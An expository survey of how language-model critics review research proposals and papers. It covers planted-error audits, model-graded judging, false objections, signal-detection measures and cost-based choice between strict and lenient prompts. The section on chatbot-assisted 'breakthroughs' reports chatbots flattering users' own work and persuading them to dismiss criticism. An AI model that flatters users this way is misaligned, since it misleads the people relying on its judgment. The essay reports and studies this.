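All three models found more errors with the checklist than with the one-sentence prompt, but the share of false objections also rose, as it would if the models had just become readier to object. The full instructions also explain how to look for each type of error. In astrophysics, Opus 4.7 found errors at about the same rate with the full instructions as with the checklist and made far fewer false objections, while Gemini improved on both measures. GPT-5.5 made fewer false objections but also found fewer errors. In machine learning, only GPT-5.5's share of false objections fell. So detailed instructions can make a critic more accurate and not just readier to object, but they don't do so reliably.

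The share of false objections can mislead, because it depends on how many true objections a reviewer makes. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 objections with the one-sentence prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the full instructions, 9 of them false. The share rose from 9% to 13%, but false objections per clean paper fell from 0.8 to 0.6. Skepthical's shares imply about 0.2 false objections per clean paper in astrophysics and 0.3 in machine learning. The reviewers did not have to accept or reject the papers, so d′ can't be calculated from these figures.

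Skepthical's main advantage was in checking citations. In astrophysics, Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it found 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which always retrieves the papers it checks, found 46.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature. Overall, Skepthical led GPT-5.5 with the checklist by less than two percentage points in either field, which could be chance.

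Combining Skepthical with Claude Code might catch more errors than Skepthical alone, which found 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics. The two reviewers' hits and misses there had a correlation of 0.27, which implies that at least one of them found about 83% of the errors and that about 49% were found by both. The combined review would also contain the false objections of both.

Most of the planted errors are slips in a finished paper rather than flaws in study design. Zubeldia and colleagues leave out missing controls and inadequate experiments because these often have no clear right answer. The audit therefore doesn't cover flaws like the unequal amounts of text in the reversed-sentence plan. The "clear" general errors, such as methods that don't match the results, come closest. The more capable systems found these less often than the "subtle" general errors, such as typos (41% against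 54% in astrophysics, and 45% against 71% in machine learning).

### Models grading models

Other language models did much of the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each compared the review with a description of the planted error and judged whether the review had caught it. The majority verdict was used, but if the judges were split or unsure, Sonnet judged the case again with the full paper. All three models agreed initially in 93.5% of cases.

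Objections to the clean copies were harder to judge. GPT-4.1 first picked out the clear objections and sorted them by type. Python code checked the numerical ones, and two models compared the citation objections with the cited papers. For general objections, a panel of three models read the paper and labeled each objection as a real issue, false or ambiguous. The panel had no answer key, because even a preprint with no planted errors can have faults of its own. Correlations between these judges ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for planted errors.

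The panel judged only about 3% of general objections false, but that figure may be too low. An objection that sounds right to all three judges counts as a real issue even if it is mistaken, and models tend to make the same mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured reviewers from their own company, but they acknowledge that their test can't detect a preference that all the judges share.

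Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical objections, including those that Skepthical had raised. These objections made up half of all the false ones, so Skepthical's rate of false objections may be low partly because the system was checking its own output.

For a single paper, one of the researchers judged whether reviewers had found the planted errors, without knowing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a reviewer with finding an error that the researcher thought the reviewer had missed. Nobody checked the false objections this way, although the panel's judges agreed with each other much less about them. Having experts mark even 200 objections would improve the audit more than adding another model to the panel.

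### Logical errors in 115 papers

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested reviewers on reasoning errors, which are closer to problems of soundness. Its system, also called ProReviewer, is a small model with 8 billion parameters that reviews a paper in about 20 steps. At each step it reads a section or looks something up, then updates a log of claims, questions and notes. It marks claims as supported, weak or invalid as it finds evidence, and every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

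The test used three altered versions of each of 115 papers from an existing data set, with one planted error per version. One version exaggerates a finding, another changes a result so that it contradicts the conclusion, and the third changes the conclusion so that it no longer fits the result. The table shows how often each system's review listed the error as a weakness.

| System | Finding | Result | Conclusion | All |
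|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer (8 billion parameters) | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 (397 billion) | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview (397 billion) | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL (8 billion) | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |

Even the best system missed nearly three-quarters of the errors, and it may have missed slightly more. GPT-5.4 nano judged whether each review had caught the error, and in a human check of 50 decisions, 88% of the detections it reported were real. The results don't show how the strongest models would do, since the largest model tested was the open model Qwen3.5-397B.

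Fang and colleagues looked at 50 missed errors of each kind. About half of the missed altered results went unnoticed because ProReviewer never compared the changed number with the relevant table or figure. The hardest of the exaggerated findings were 12 that reversed cause and effect. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound reasonable, so a reviewer has to work out which one the experiment supports.

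In 44% of the cases where ProReviewer's review missed an altered conclusion, ProReviewer had noted the inconsistency in its log but raised other complaints in the review instead, such as missing baselines. A second pass over the log to find entries that undermine the main conclusion might recover some of these errors.

The log also lets people check where a comment came from. Two human reviewers checked 120 of ProReviewer's comments, half of them strengths and half weaknesses. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the comments, but only 87.2% of those entries matched the paper, so a comment can have support in the log and still be wrong about the paper. Some of the mismatched entries had a number from the wrong row of a table, or an explanation that the paper never gave.

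Fang and colleagues tested only altered papers, so they did not count false objections. A reviewer that complained about every claim would have scored well. The data set includes the original version of each paper, and running the same systems on those would show how often they raise false objections.

### What 45 scientists thought of the comments

Kim and colleagues collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences, and split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating criticisms of papers in their own subfields. They first judged whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones. For those with at least marginal significance, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

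The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also read each paper's supplementary files and code. On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models scored about as well as the top-rated humans, and all three outscored the lowest-rated human on every measure.

But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. They did well on the composite because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The AI reviews might suit an editor who wants useful suggestions better than one who worries about dismissing sound work.

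The format probably helped the AI reviewers too. They could make at most five criticisms and had to back each one with quotations. The human reviewers had no such limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms each, so they had more room for minor points.

The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share. Three of them accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's standard methods, lost track of material in long papers and supplements, or overstated minor issues. The first could easily hurt unconventional work, since a reviewer without knowledge of the standard methods can't tell whether a departure from them is sensible or mistaken.

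The study also suggests that the first AI reviewer added to a human panel brings new points, but that a second or third will repeat many of them. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as a second human did (25.8%). About a quarter of the AI criticisms resembled nothing that any human had raised. On a separate measure of overlap, however, pairs of AI reviewers shared 21.0% of their points, compared with only 3.1% for pairs of humans.

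All 82 papers had been published, and the scientists rated only criticisms that reviewers had made. The study therefore measures how good the objections are, but not how many flaws went unnoticed or how often an AI reviewer would approve an unsound paper. Researchers can measure both by planting errors in papers.

### Crossing soundness with conventionality

None of these audits shows whether a critic rates a sound plan lower because its claim is unfamiliar. The crossed test suggested earlier could show this, since it pairs each plan, sound or unsound, with both a familiar and an unfamiliar claim.

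The reversed-sentence proposal can serve as one item. It needs a conventional twin, such as a proposal claiming that training on documents arranged from easy to hard makes a model plan further ahead. Sorting training material by difficulty is a familiar idea. Each claim then appears with two plans that differ only in the amount of training text:

| Claim | Same amount of text for both models | Twice as much text for the specially ordered model |
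|---|---|---|
| Reversed sentences (unconventional) | Sound | Unsound |
| Easy documents first (conventional) | Sound | Unsound |

The extra text confounds both claims in the same way. The original plan's other weaknesses must be fixed, or the "sound" versions won't be sound. All four versions should call for training several models of each kind, all of the same size, and reporting scores separately for short and long problems. The versions should also be about the same length, since length alone was a useful clue on SoundnessBench.

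A carelessly written twin can introduce a new flaw. For example, if the conventional claim were about training on solved puzzles, the puzzles might resemble the benchmark's problems, giving that version a second confound.

Experts should check the labels, but nobody should see more than one version of an item. One group would read only the claims and rate how familiar and how likely each one is, since a claim can be new without being implausible. A second group would read whole proposals and look for flaws. The claim may sway these experts too, as results swayed the journal reviewers in *Publication Prejudices*, so a third group could judge the plans with neutral labels such as "ordering A" in place of the claim. The experimenter would keep an item only if the second and third groups agreed that the planted flaw was serious and that the sound version had no other serious flaw.

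Experimental results can support some of the labels. For example, training one model on twice as much ordinary text as another would show whether the extra text alone raises planning scores. A sound test can refute its hypothesis, so whether reversed sentences improve planning is irrelevant to those labels.

### Reading the four cells

The critic reads each version in a new conversation and gives a verdict. The table shows the rejection rates of four invented critics that all treat conventional proposals in the same way.

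| Critic | Conventional: sound / unsound rejected | Unconventional: sound / unsound rejected | d′: conventional → unconventional | c: conventional → unconventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 20% / 70% | 20% / 70% | 1.4 → 1.4 | +0.2 → +0.2 |
| Suspicious of new ideas | 20% / 70% | 37% / 85% | 1.4 → 1.4 | +0.2 → −0.4 |
| Impressed by new ideas | 20% / 70% | 9% / 51% | 1.4 → 1.4 | +0.2 → +0.7 |
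| Confused by new ideas | 20% / 70% | 35% / 55% | 1.4 → 0.5 | +0.2 → +0.1 |

The suspicious critic and the confused critic both reject over a third of the sound unconventional plans, and a test with only sound plans could hardly distinguish them. They need different remedies because the suspicious critic can still recognise a flaw, while the confused critic has lost the ability to tell flawed plans from sound ones. A higher threshold for rejecting unconventional claims could help the suspicious critic, but no threshold would restore the ability the confused critic has lost.

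The experimenter should also record the reason for each rejection. A critic might reject the unsound reversed-sentence plan because the claim sounds odd, without noticing the extra text, and the verdict would still count as correct in the table. If the critic names the unequal text in 65% of the conventional plans that have it but only 45% of the unconventional ones, it checks unfamiliar ideas less carefully, whatever its rejection rates are.

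A critic that approves or rejects nearly everything will seem even-handed, because its approval rates for conventional and unconventional claims can barely differ. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 avoids this and lets the experimenter compare the area under the curve for the two kinds of claim.

### How many proposals the test needs

Suppose a critic rejects 20% of sound conventional plans and 30% of sound unconventional ones. If the two sets of plans are unrelated, the number needed in each set is roughly

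n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 0.2 and 0.3, n is about 290, or 1,160 proposals for all four cells.

Twins reduce this number because they share the same plan and differ only in the claim. The number of pairs needed then depends on how often the critic gives the twins different verdicts. If it rejects only the unconventional twin in 15% of pairs and only the conventional one in 5%, about 155 pairs are enough, or 620 proposals across the four versions. If those shares are 20% and 10%, it takes about 235 pairs.

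A larger sample is needed to show that the penalty for being unconventional is ten points larger for sound plans than for unsound ones, which would distinguish the confused critic from the suspicious one. Under the first set of assumptions, this requires about 300 topics and 1,200 proposals. Running the critic many times on a few topics can't replace a larger set of topics, because it would only measure the critic's behaviour on those few more precisely.

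Existing data sets supply some of the parts. SoundnessBench has enough proposals, some with expert judgments, but its sound and unsound proposals are about different subjects. Tampered ML comes closer, because each of its 1,858 pairs contains a plan and a nearly identical copy with one flaw. But neither these two data sets nor the two sets of papers with planted errors pair the same plan with both a conventional and an unconventional claim.

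An experimenter could start with a few hundred Tampered ML pairs and write a second claim for each. Some plans won't suit a second claim, and experts would still need to check every item, since an estimated 14% of the existing pairs are invalid.

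## Choosing how charitable the critic should be

Even a critic that treats conventional and unconventional claims alike needs a threshold for rejecting ideas. Telling it to be charitable or strict is a way of setting that threshold. The better setting depends on how many of the ideas are unsound, and on how harmful it is to reject a sound idea or accept an unsound one.

### When a strict prompt beats a lenient one

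Let p be the share of ideas that are unsound, A the cost of a false acceptance and D the cost of a false dismissal, with both costs in the same unit, such as hours of work. A critic's mistakes then cost, on average per idea:

p × A × (share of unsound ideas approved) + (1 − p) × D × (share of sound ideas rejected)

On SoundnessBench, the strict prompt lowered the mean rate of false acceptance by 54.1 percentage points and raised the rate of false dismissal by 55.6. It is the cheaper prompt when it saves more than it adds:

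0.541 × p × A > 0.556 × (1 − p) × D

A/D > 1.03 × (1 − p)/p

This calculation uses the average rates from Ho and colleagues' paper but does not appear in it. If 90% of ideas are unsound, the strict prompt is better when a false acceptance is more than 0.11 times as bad as a false dismissal. That threshold rises to 1.03 if half are unsound, and to about 9.2 if only 10% are.

A critic also has to do better than no critic. Approving every idea unread has an expected loss of p × A per idea, and rejecting every idea unread has an expected loss of (1 − p) × D. The table shows which of the four policies has the lowest expected loss for different values of A/D.

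| Share of ideas unsound | Approve all unread | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt | Reject all unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 9.2 | 9.2 to 16 | above 16 |
| 50% | below 0.32 | 0.32 to 1.03 | 1.03 to 1.8 | above 1.8 |
| 90% | below 0.035 | 0.035 to 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.20 | above 0.20 |
| 99% | below 0.003 | 0.003 to 0.010 | 0.010 to 0.018 | above 0.018 |

The strict prompt is the best choice only in a narrow range. If 90% of ideas are unsound and accepting an unsound idea is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the strict prompt easily beats the lenient one, but rejecting every idea unread does even better. A critic that was better at telling sound ideas from unsound ones would widen the ranges in both middle columns.

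Models vary widely around these averages. The factor, 1.03 on average, is 0.62 for LLaMA-3.3-70B and 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6, so their strict prompts become worthwhile sooner. For GPT-5.4 it is 2.1, and its strict prompt is no different from rejecting everything unread. The factor also depends on the labels, averaging 1.2 on the 260 proposals where experts and reviewers agreed.

### Brainstorming with an expert

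An expert can discard a bad idea from a list of rough ones in minutes, so a false acceptance wastes little time. Suppose 90% of the ideas are unsound and each takes five minutes to discard. If losing a sound idea is as bad as losing an hour of work, A/D is 0.08 and a lenient prompt is best. If it is as bad as losing a working day, A/D is 0.01 and the expert should read everything.

In that case the critic can still comment on the ideas or sort them, but it shouldn't remove any. SoundnessBench's strict prompt would have hidden almost two-thirds of the sound ideas from somebody who could have judged them quickly.

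A new student may need a stricter critic for the same list. A student who can't spot the unequal amounts of text in the reversed-sentence plan might spend weeks on the experiment, so a false acceptance would waste hundreds of times as much of the student's time as the expert's.

### Deciding which experiments get scarce computing time

When computing time is limited, an unsound experiment takes the place of another one. Wrongly rejecting a sound proposal may do little harm, because a different sound proposal can use the time. The amount of harm depends on how many experiments can be run.

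Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals, half of them unsound. At SoundnessBench's average rates, the lenient prompt approves 83, of which 46 are sound, and the strict prompt approves 28, of which 18 are sound. If the laboratory has time for ten experiments and picks them at random from the approved proposals, it will run about 5.5 sound ones with the lenient prompt and 6.5 with the strict one. If it has time for 60, the lenient prompt yields 33 sound experiments, while the strict one yields 18 and leaves more than half of that time unused.

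Ranking the proposals avoids this choice. If the critic rates each proposal and the laboratory runs the ten with the highest ratings, seven or eight should be sound. This assumes that the ratings separate sound from unsound proposals about as well as the verdicts did (a d′ of 0.5 to 0.75), and that they are equally spread out in both groups.

### A stranger's claimed breakthrough

Since 2025, many people without a research background have come to believe that they made a scientific discovery with a chatbot's help. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a 2025 post by the user eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, advises them to check their idea even if they are confident in it. It argues that most new scientific ideas turn out to be wrong, and that far more people have been fooled by a chatbot than have made a real breakthrough with one.

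The post's warning signs include a chatbot confirming the breakthrough in a long conversation or with its memory turned on, and an author who has never published peer-reviewed work in the field. These are good reasons to expect a problem, but none is a flaw in the idea. They belong with prior plausibility, and a critic that cited them as objections would be judging the author instead of the argument.

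The recommended check uses a different model, ideally through a new account, with memory and personalisation off. The author should decide how much weight to give the answer before seeing it. The prompt then asks the model to:

- summarise the project in 200 words
- assess separately how valid and how novel it is
- say whether it is science, art or something else, and whether the mathematics is correct
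- judge whether it is one of the interesting projects that people carry out with language models or one of the cases where somebody has been fooled
- keep several hypotheses in mind throughout, with a probability for each
- finish with an email to the author.

The prompt never mentions that the user wrote the document, because models often praise work that a user presents as their own. It also uses several methods described earlier, including a restatement before the criticism and separate questions about validity and novelty. The post reports no error rates for it.

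If the idea survives, the author should turn it into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly record its predictions, and run an experiment that could refute it. They should ask scientists for feedback only after running the experiment, and include a short summary and a link to the model's evaluation.

Some commenters thought this bar was too high. One objected that plenty of science has no hypothesis or no experiment, such as observational studies, new equipment, or a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the current one. Readers might also feel that the requirements were meant to exclude them. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would use any exception to excuse themselves, and asked for ways to avoid discouraging valid work. In effect, eggsyntax tolerated more false dismissals to prevent false acceptances.

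Another commenter doubted that anyone doing meaningful new research with a language model would fail to see that the model couldn't verify it. That would put p close to 100%. Eggsyntax thought this was too strong and cited blind tests in which judges rated models' ideas at least as highly as people's.

Even if 99% of such claims are unsound, a strict critic isn't always best. Suppose a scientist needs an hour to check each claim the critic approves. Rejecting every claim unread is best if missing a sound idea is as bad as losing less than about 54 hours of work. The strict prompt is best from there up to about 96 hours, and the lenient prompt up to about 310. Beyond that, the scientist should read every claim. Most sound ideas are minor, so the average loss may be low, but one breakthrough could raise it enormously.

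The author faces different risks. A false acceptance might mean another year on a mistaken theory, while a false dismissal might end a good project. The author can treat a rejection as a question to answer, which reduces the harm of false dismissals without making the critic more lenient. If the critic identifies the step that fails and what would repair it, a wrongly rejected author has something specific to reply to. A commenter similarly proposed asking the model what evidence the field would expect instead of asking for a yes or no.

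However, the post warns authors replying to the criticism not to show it to the original chatbot, which may persuade them to dismiss it. The new model can also become too agreeable over a long conversation, according to the post.

### What instructions change

SoundnessBench suggests that stricter wording mainly moves a critic's threshold. Two larger tests of wording support this, although both concern safety decisions, not research.

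Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models harmful and harmless requests under many system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. They treated a harmful request as the signal and a refusal as the positive response, so a lower c again means a critic readier to reject. Eight kinds of prompt set different priorities, such as refusing harmful requests or answering directly. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with added instructions for when the model was unsure.

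| Version of the prompt | Mean d′ | Mean c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a rule for unsure cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

Clearer prompts made models readier to refuse, but the small differences in d′ could be due to chance. Whether a prompt gave priority to refusing or to answering mattered more. Mean c was 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 under those that put answering first, and c was lower under the refusing-first prompts for all 13 models. The kind of prompt affected d′ much less, and in different directions for different models. Mean d′ was slightly lower under prompts that told models to answer only when the evidence supported it than under prompts to answer directly (2.25 against 2.46).

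The choice of model had by far the largest effect on discrimination, so someone who wants a critic that is better at finding flaws, not just stricter, should probably try another model before rewriting the prompt.

The study tested the three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 of the requests, and the other models on 850. A small language model sorted the responses, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample.

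*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. Each judge read the same 200 records under a strict policy and a lenient one. Both policies covered the same risks, but the strict one said "must not" where the lenient one said "should avoid", and it counted any violation, while the lenient one counted only clear and significant ones. Depending on the judge, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed. Across five judges, 515 of the 516 changes were from "unsafe" to "safe".

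The two policies call for different verdicts, so these changes are not errors. They show how far a few words can move a threshold, but not whether the judges discriminated better under one policy than the other.

More worrying, rewording that should have made no difference also changed verdicts. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without altering them, changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, on top of those that changed when it repeated the task with the same wording. The largest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess. Tidying up a critic's prompt may therefore make the critic stricter or more lenient by accident.

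### Asking for a probability

A critic that reports how likely an idea is to be unsound leaves the threshold to the reader. If that probability is q, approving the idea has an expected cost of q × A and rejecting it a cost of (1 − q) × D. The reader should reject it when

q > D / (A + D)

The threshold for dismissal is 90% if a false dismissal is nine times as bad as a false acceptance, and 50% if the two are equally bad. An expert and a student can use the same report with different thresholds.

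Models do poorly when the prompt tells them how bad each kind of error would be and leaves the decision to them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could decline to answer hard questions but rarely did, even when the prompt stated a heavy penalty for wrong answers. Telling them to use their confidence in deciding barely helped, although applying the best rule to the confidence they reported could have improved their scores. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B only partly followed a stated confidence threshold. When the threshold rose by ten points, the model's confidence had to rise by about 15 points for it to be equally willing to answer. So the critic should supply the probability, and a person or a simple program should apply the threshold.

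The same goes for the share of unsound ideas. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six open models and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. When told how common each kind was, the original models adjusted their answers too little and most of the post-trained ones adjusted too much. A critic told that 90% of proposals are unsound might also overreact.

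The critic's probabilities are easy to adjust afterwards for a different share of unsound ideas. Suppose its probabilities are accurate on a set where half the ideas are unsound, and it gives one idea a 60% chance of being unsound, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If 90% of the ideas it reviews in practice are unsound, the odds are nine times as high, 13.5 to 1, which is a probability of 93%.

All of this depends on the probabilities being informative, and the confidence ratings in the restaurant study were not always informative. A user should test the probabilities on proposals with known labels, checking that about 70% of the ideas rated 70% likely to be unsound are unsound.

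### Allowing "cannot tell"

A third answer, referring the idea to an expert, is worthwhile when the expert can settle doubtful cases in a reasonable time. Let H be the time a referral takes, assuming the expert judges correctly. On average, referring loses less time than approving when q is above H/A, and less than rejecting when q is below 1 − H/D. If either mistake loses ten hours and a referral takes two, the critic should refer every idea with q between 20% and 80%. If a referral takes five hours or more, it never saves time over the better of approving and rejecting.

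Prompts can encourage this kind of answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts that prioritized clarifying ambiguous requests raised the share of clarifying responses from 32% to 47%. But a critic could avoid all mistakes by always answering "cannot tell", which would save no work, so any test should report how often it gives that answer alongside the two error rates.

For the reversed-sentence plan, "cannot tell" is a reasonable answer about the size of the models but not about the unequal text. The prompt should therefore require a critic that answers "cannot tell" to name the missing information, so that it can't use that answer to avoid a clear verdict.

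### A lenient pass, then a strict one

Another design uses a lenient pass to find promising ideas and a strict pass to examine the weakest step of each. The two prompts could read:

> On the first pass, approve the proposal unless its text shows a flaw that would make the hoped-for result uninformative. If you approve it, quote the step you trust least.

> **Second pass.** Here are a proposal and one step from it. Assume everything else is sound. Could a fault in this step produce the hoped-for result even if the conclusion were false? Approve the proposal only if its text rules this out. If the text doesn't address it, answer "cannot tell" and say what the author needs to add.

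Applying a general strict prompt to the proposals a lenient prompt approves would achieve little. If their errors were independent, the two prompts together would approve 15% of unsound proposals and 33% of sound ones at SoundnessBench's average rates, compared with 20% and 36% for the strict prompt alone. Any substantial gain has to come from examining one step more closely.

The weak point is the first pass's choice of step. If that pass approves the reversed-sentence plan and names the planning benchmark as its weakest step, the second pass will never look at the unequal text. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) tested a related design on scientific papers with figures that contradict their text. A model listed three suspect figures, then reviewed the paper again with its own list. Even in the 64 runs where the list included a figure that was at fault, the second review diagnosed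 the problem in only four. When the researchers pointed the model to the single right figure, it diagnosed 13. Pointing to the figure also gave away part of the answer, so the gap doesn't show that three suspects were too many.

Checking several steps in separate calls would catch more flaws but also reject more sound proposals. If each check wrongly rejects a sound step 10% of the time, three independent checks will reject 27% of sound proposals.

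A critic can also use two passes on objections instead of ideas, first listing every possible flaw and then discarding those it can't confirm. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), one model searches published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and a second model rechecks each one to remove false alarms. Both models are told to ignore experimental design, so a critic of research plans would need a version that covers it. The second pass only removes objections, so it can't catch flaws the first pass missed.

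### Setting the threshold

To compare designs fairly, an experimenter can hold one error rate fixed and measure the other:

1. Decide which error to limit, and to what rate. For brainstorming, that might mean dismissing at most 5% of sound ideas. For expensive experiments, it might mean approving at most 20% of unsound ones.
2. Divide a set of proposals with known labels, such as the crossed set described earlier, into two halves. Keep all versions of the same proposal in the same half.
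3. Have each design rate every proposal from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be unsound.
4. On the first half, find the cut-off at which each design just meets the limit.
5. On the second half, apply those cut-offs, check that the limit still holds, and choose the design with the lowest rate of the other error.

Suppose a critic dismisses 10% of sound proposals with either a plain prompt or a steelman-first prompt, each with its own cut-off, but approves 60% of unsound proposals with the plain prompt and only 45% with the steelman-first prompt. The steelman-first prompt is then better at separating sound from unsound proposals at that setting, and its tone doesn't explain the difference. Rates measured on small test sets can be misleading, however. If a critic dismisses 10 of 100 sound proposals, its true dismissal rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 17%.

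The temperature setting is a poor way to adjust strictness. In human experiments, changing the rewards for each answer shifts the threshold without changing discrimination. Temperature can affect both, and it also changes the answers themselves. In tests by Cacioli, one model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59% at the lowest temperature to 34% at the highest.

The cut-off needs rechecking after every change of model, even a minor one. Dong and colleagues measured how much evidence 44 open models needed before they judged that using a tool was wise. Of two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, the same size and a few months apart, one was too reluctant to say "yes" and the other too ready. Those judgments were about household tools, but the models tested on SoundnessBench also responded very differently from one another to the same strict prompt.

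Edits to the prompt need the same check, as the reworded safety policies showed. The experimenter should compare ratings as well as verdicts because, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out, a judge whose "yes" becomes less confident still looks consistent, while the same drift on a five-point scale would change the score.
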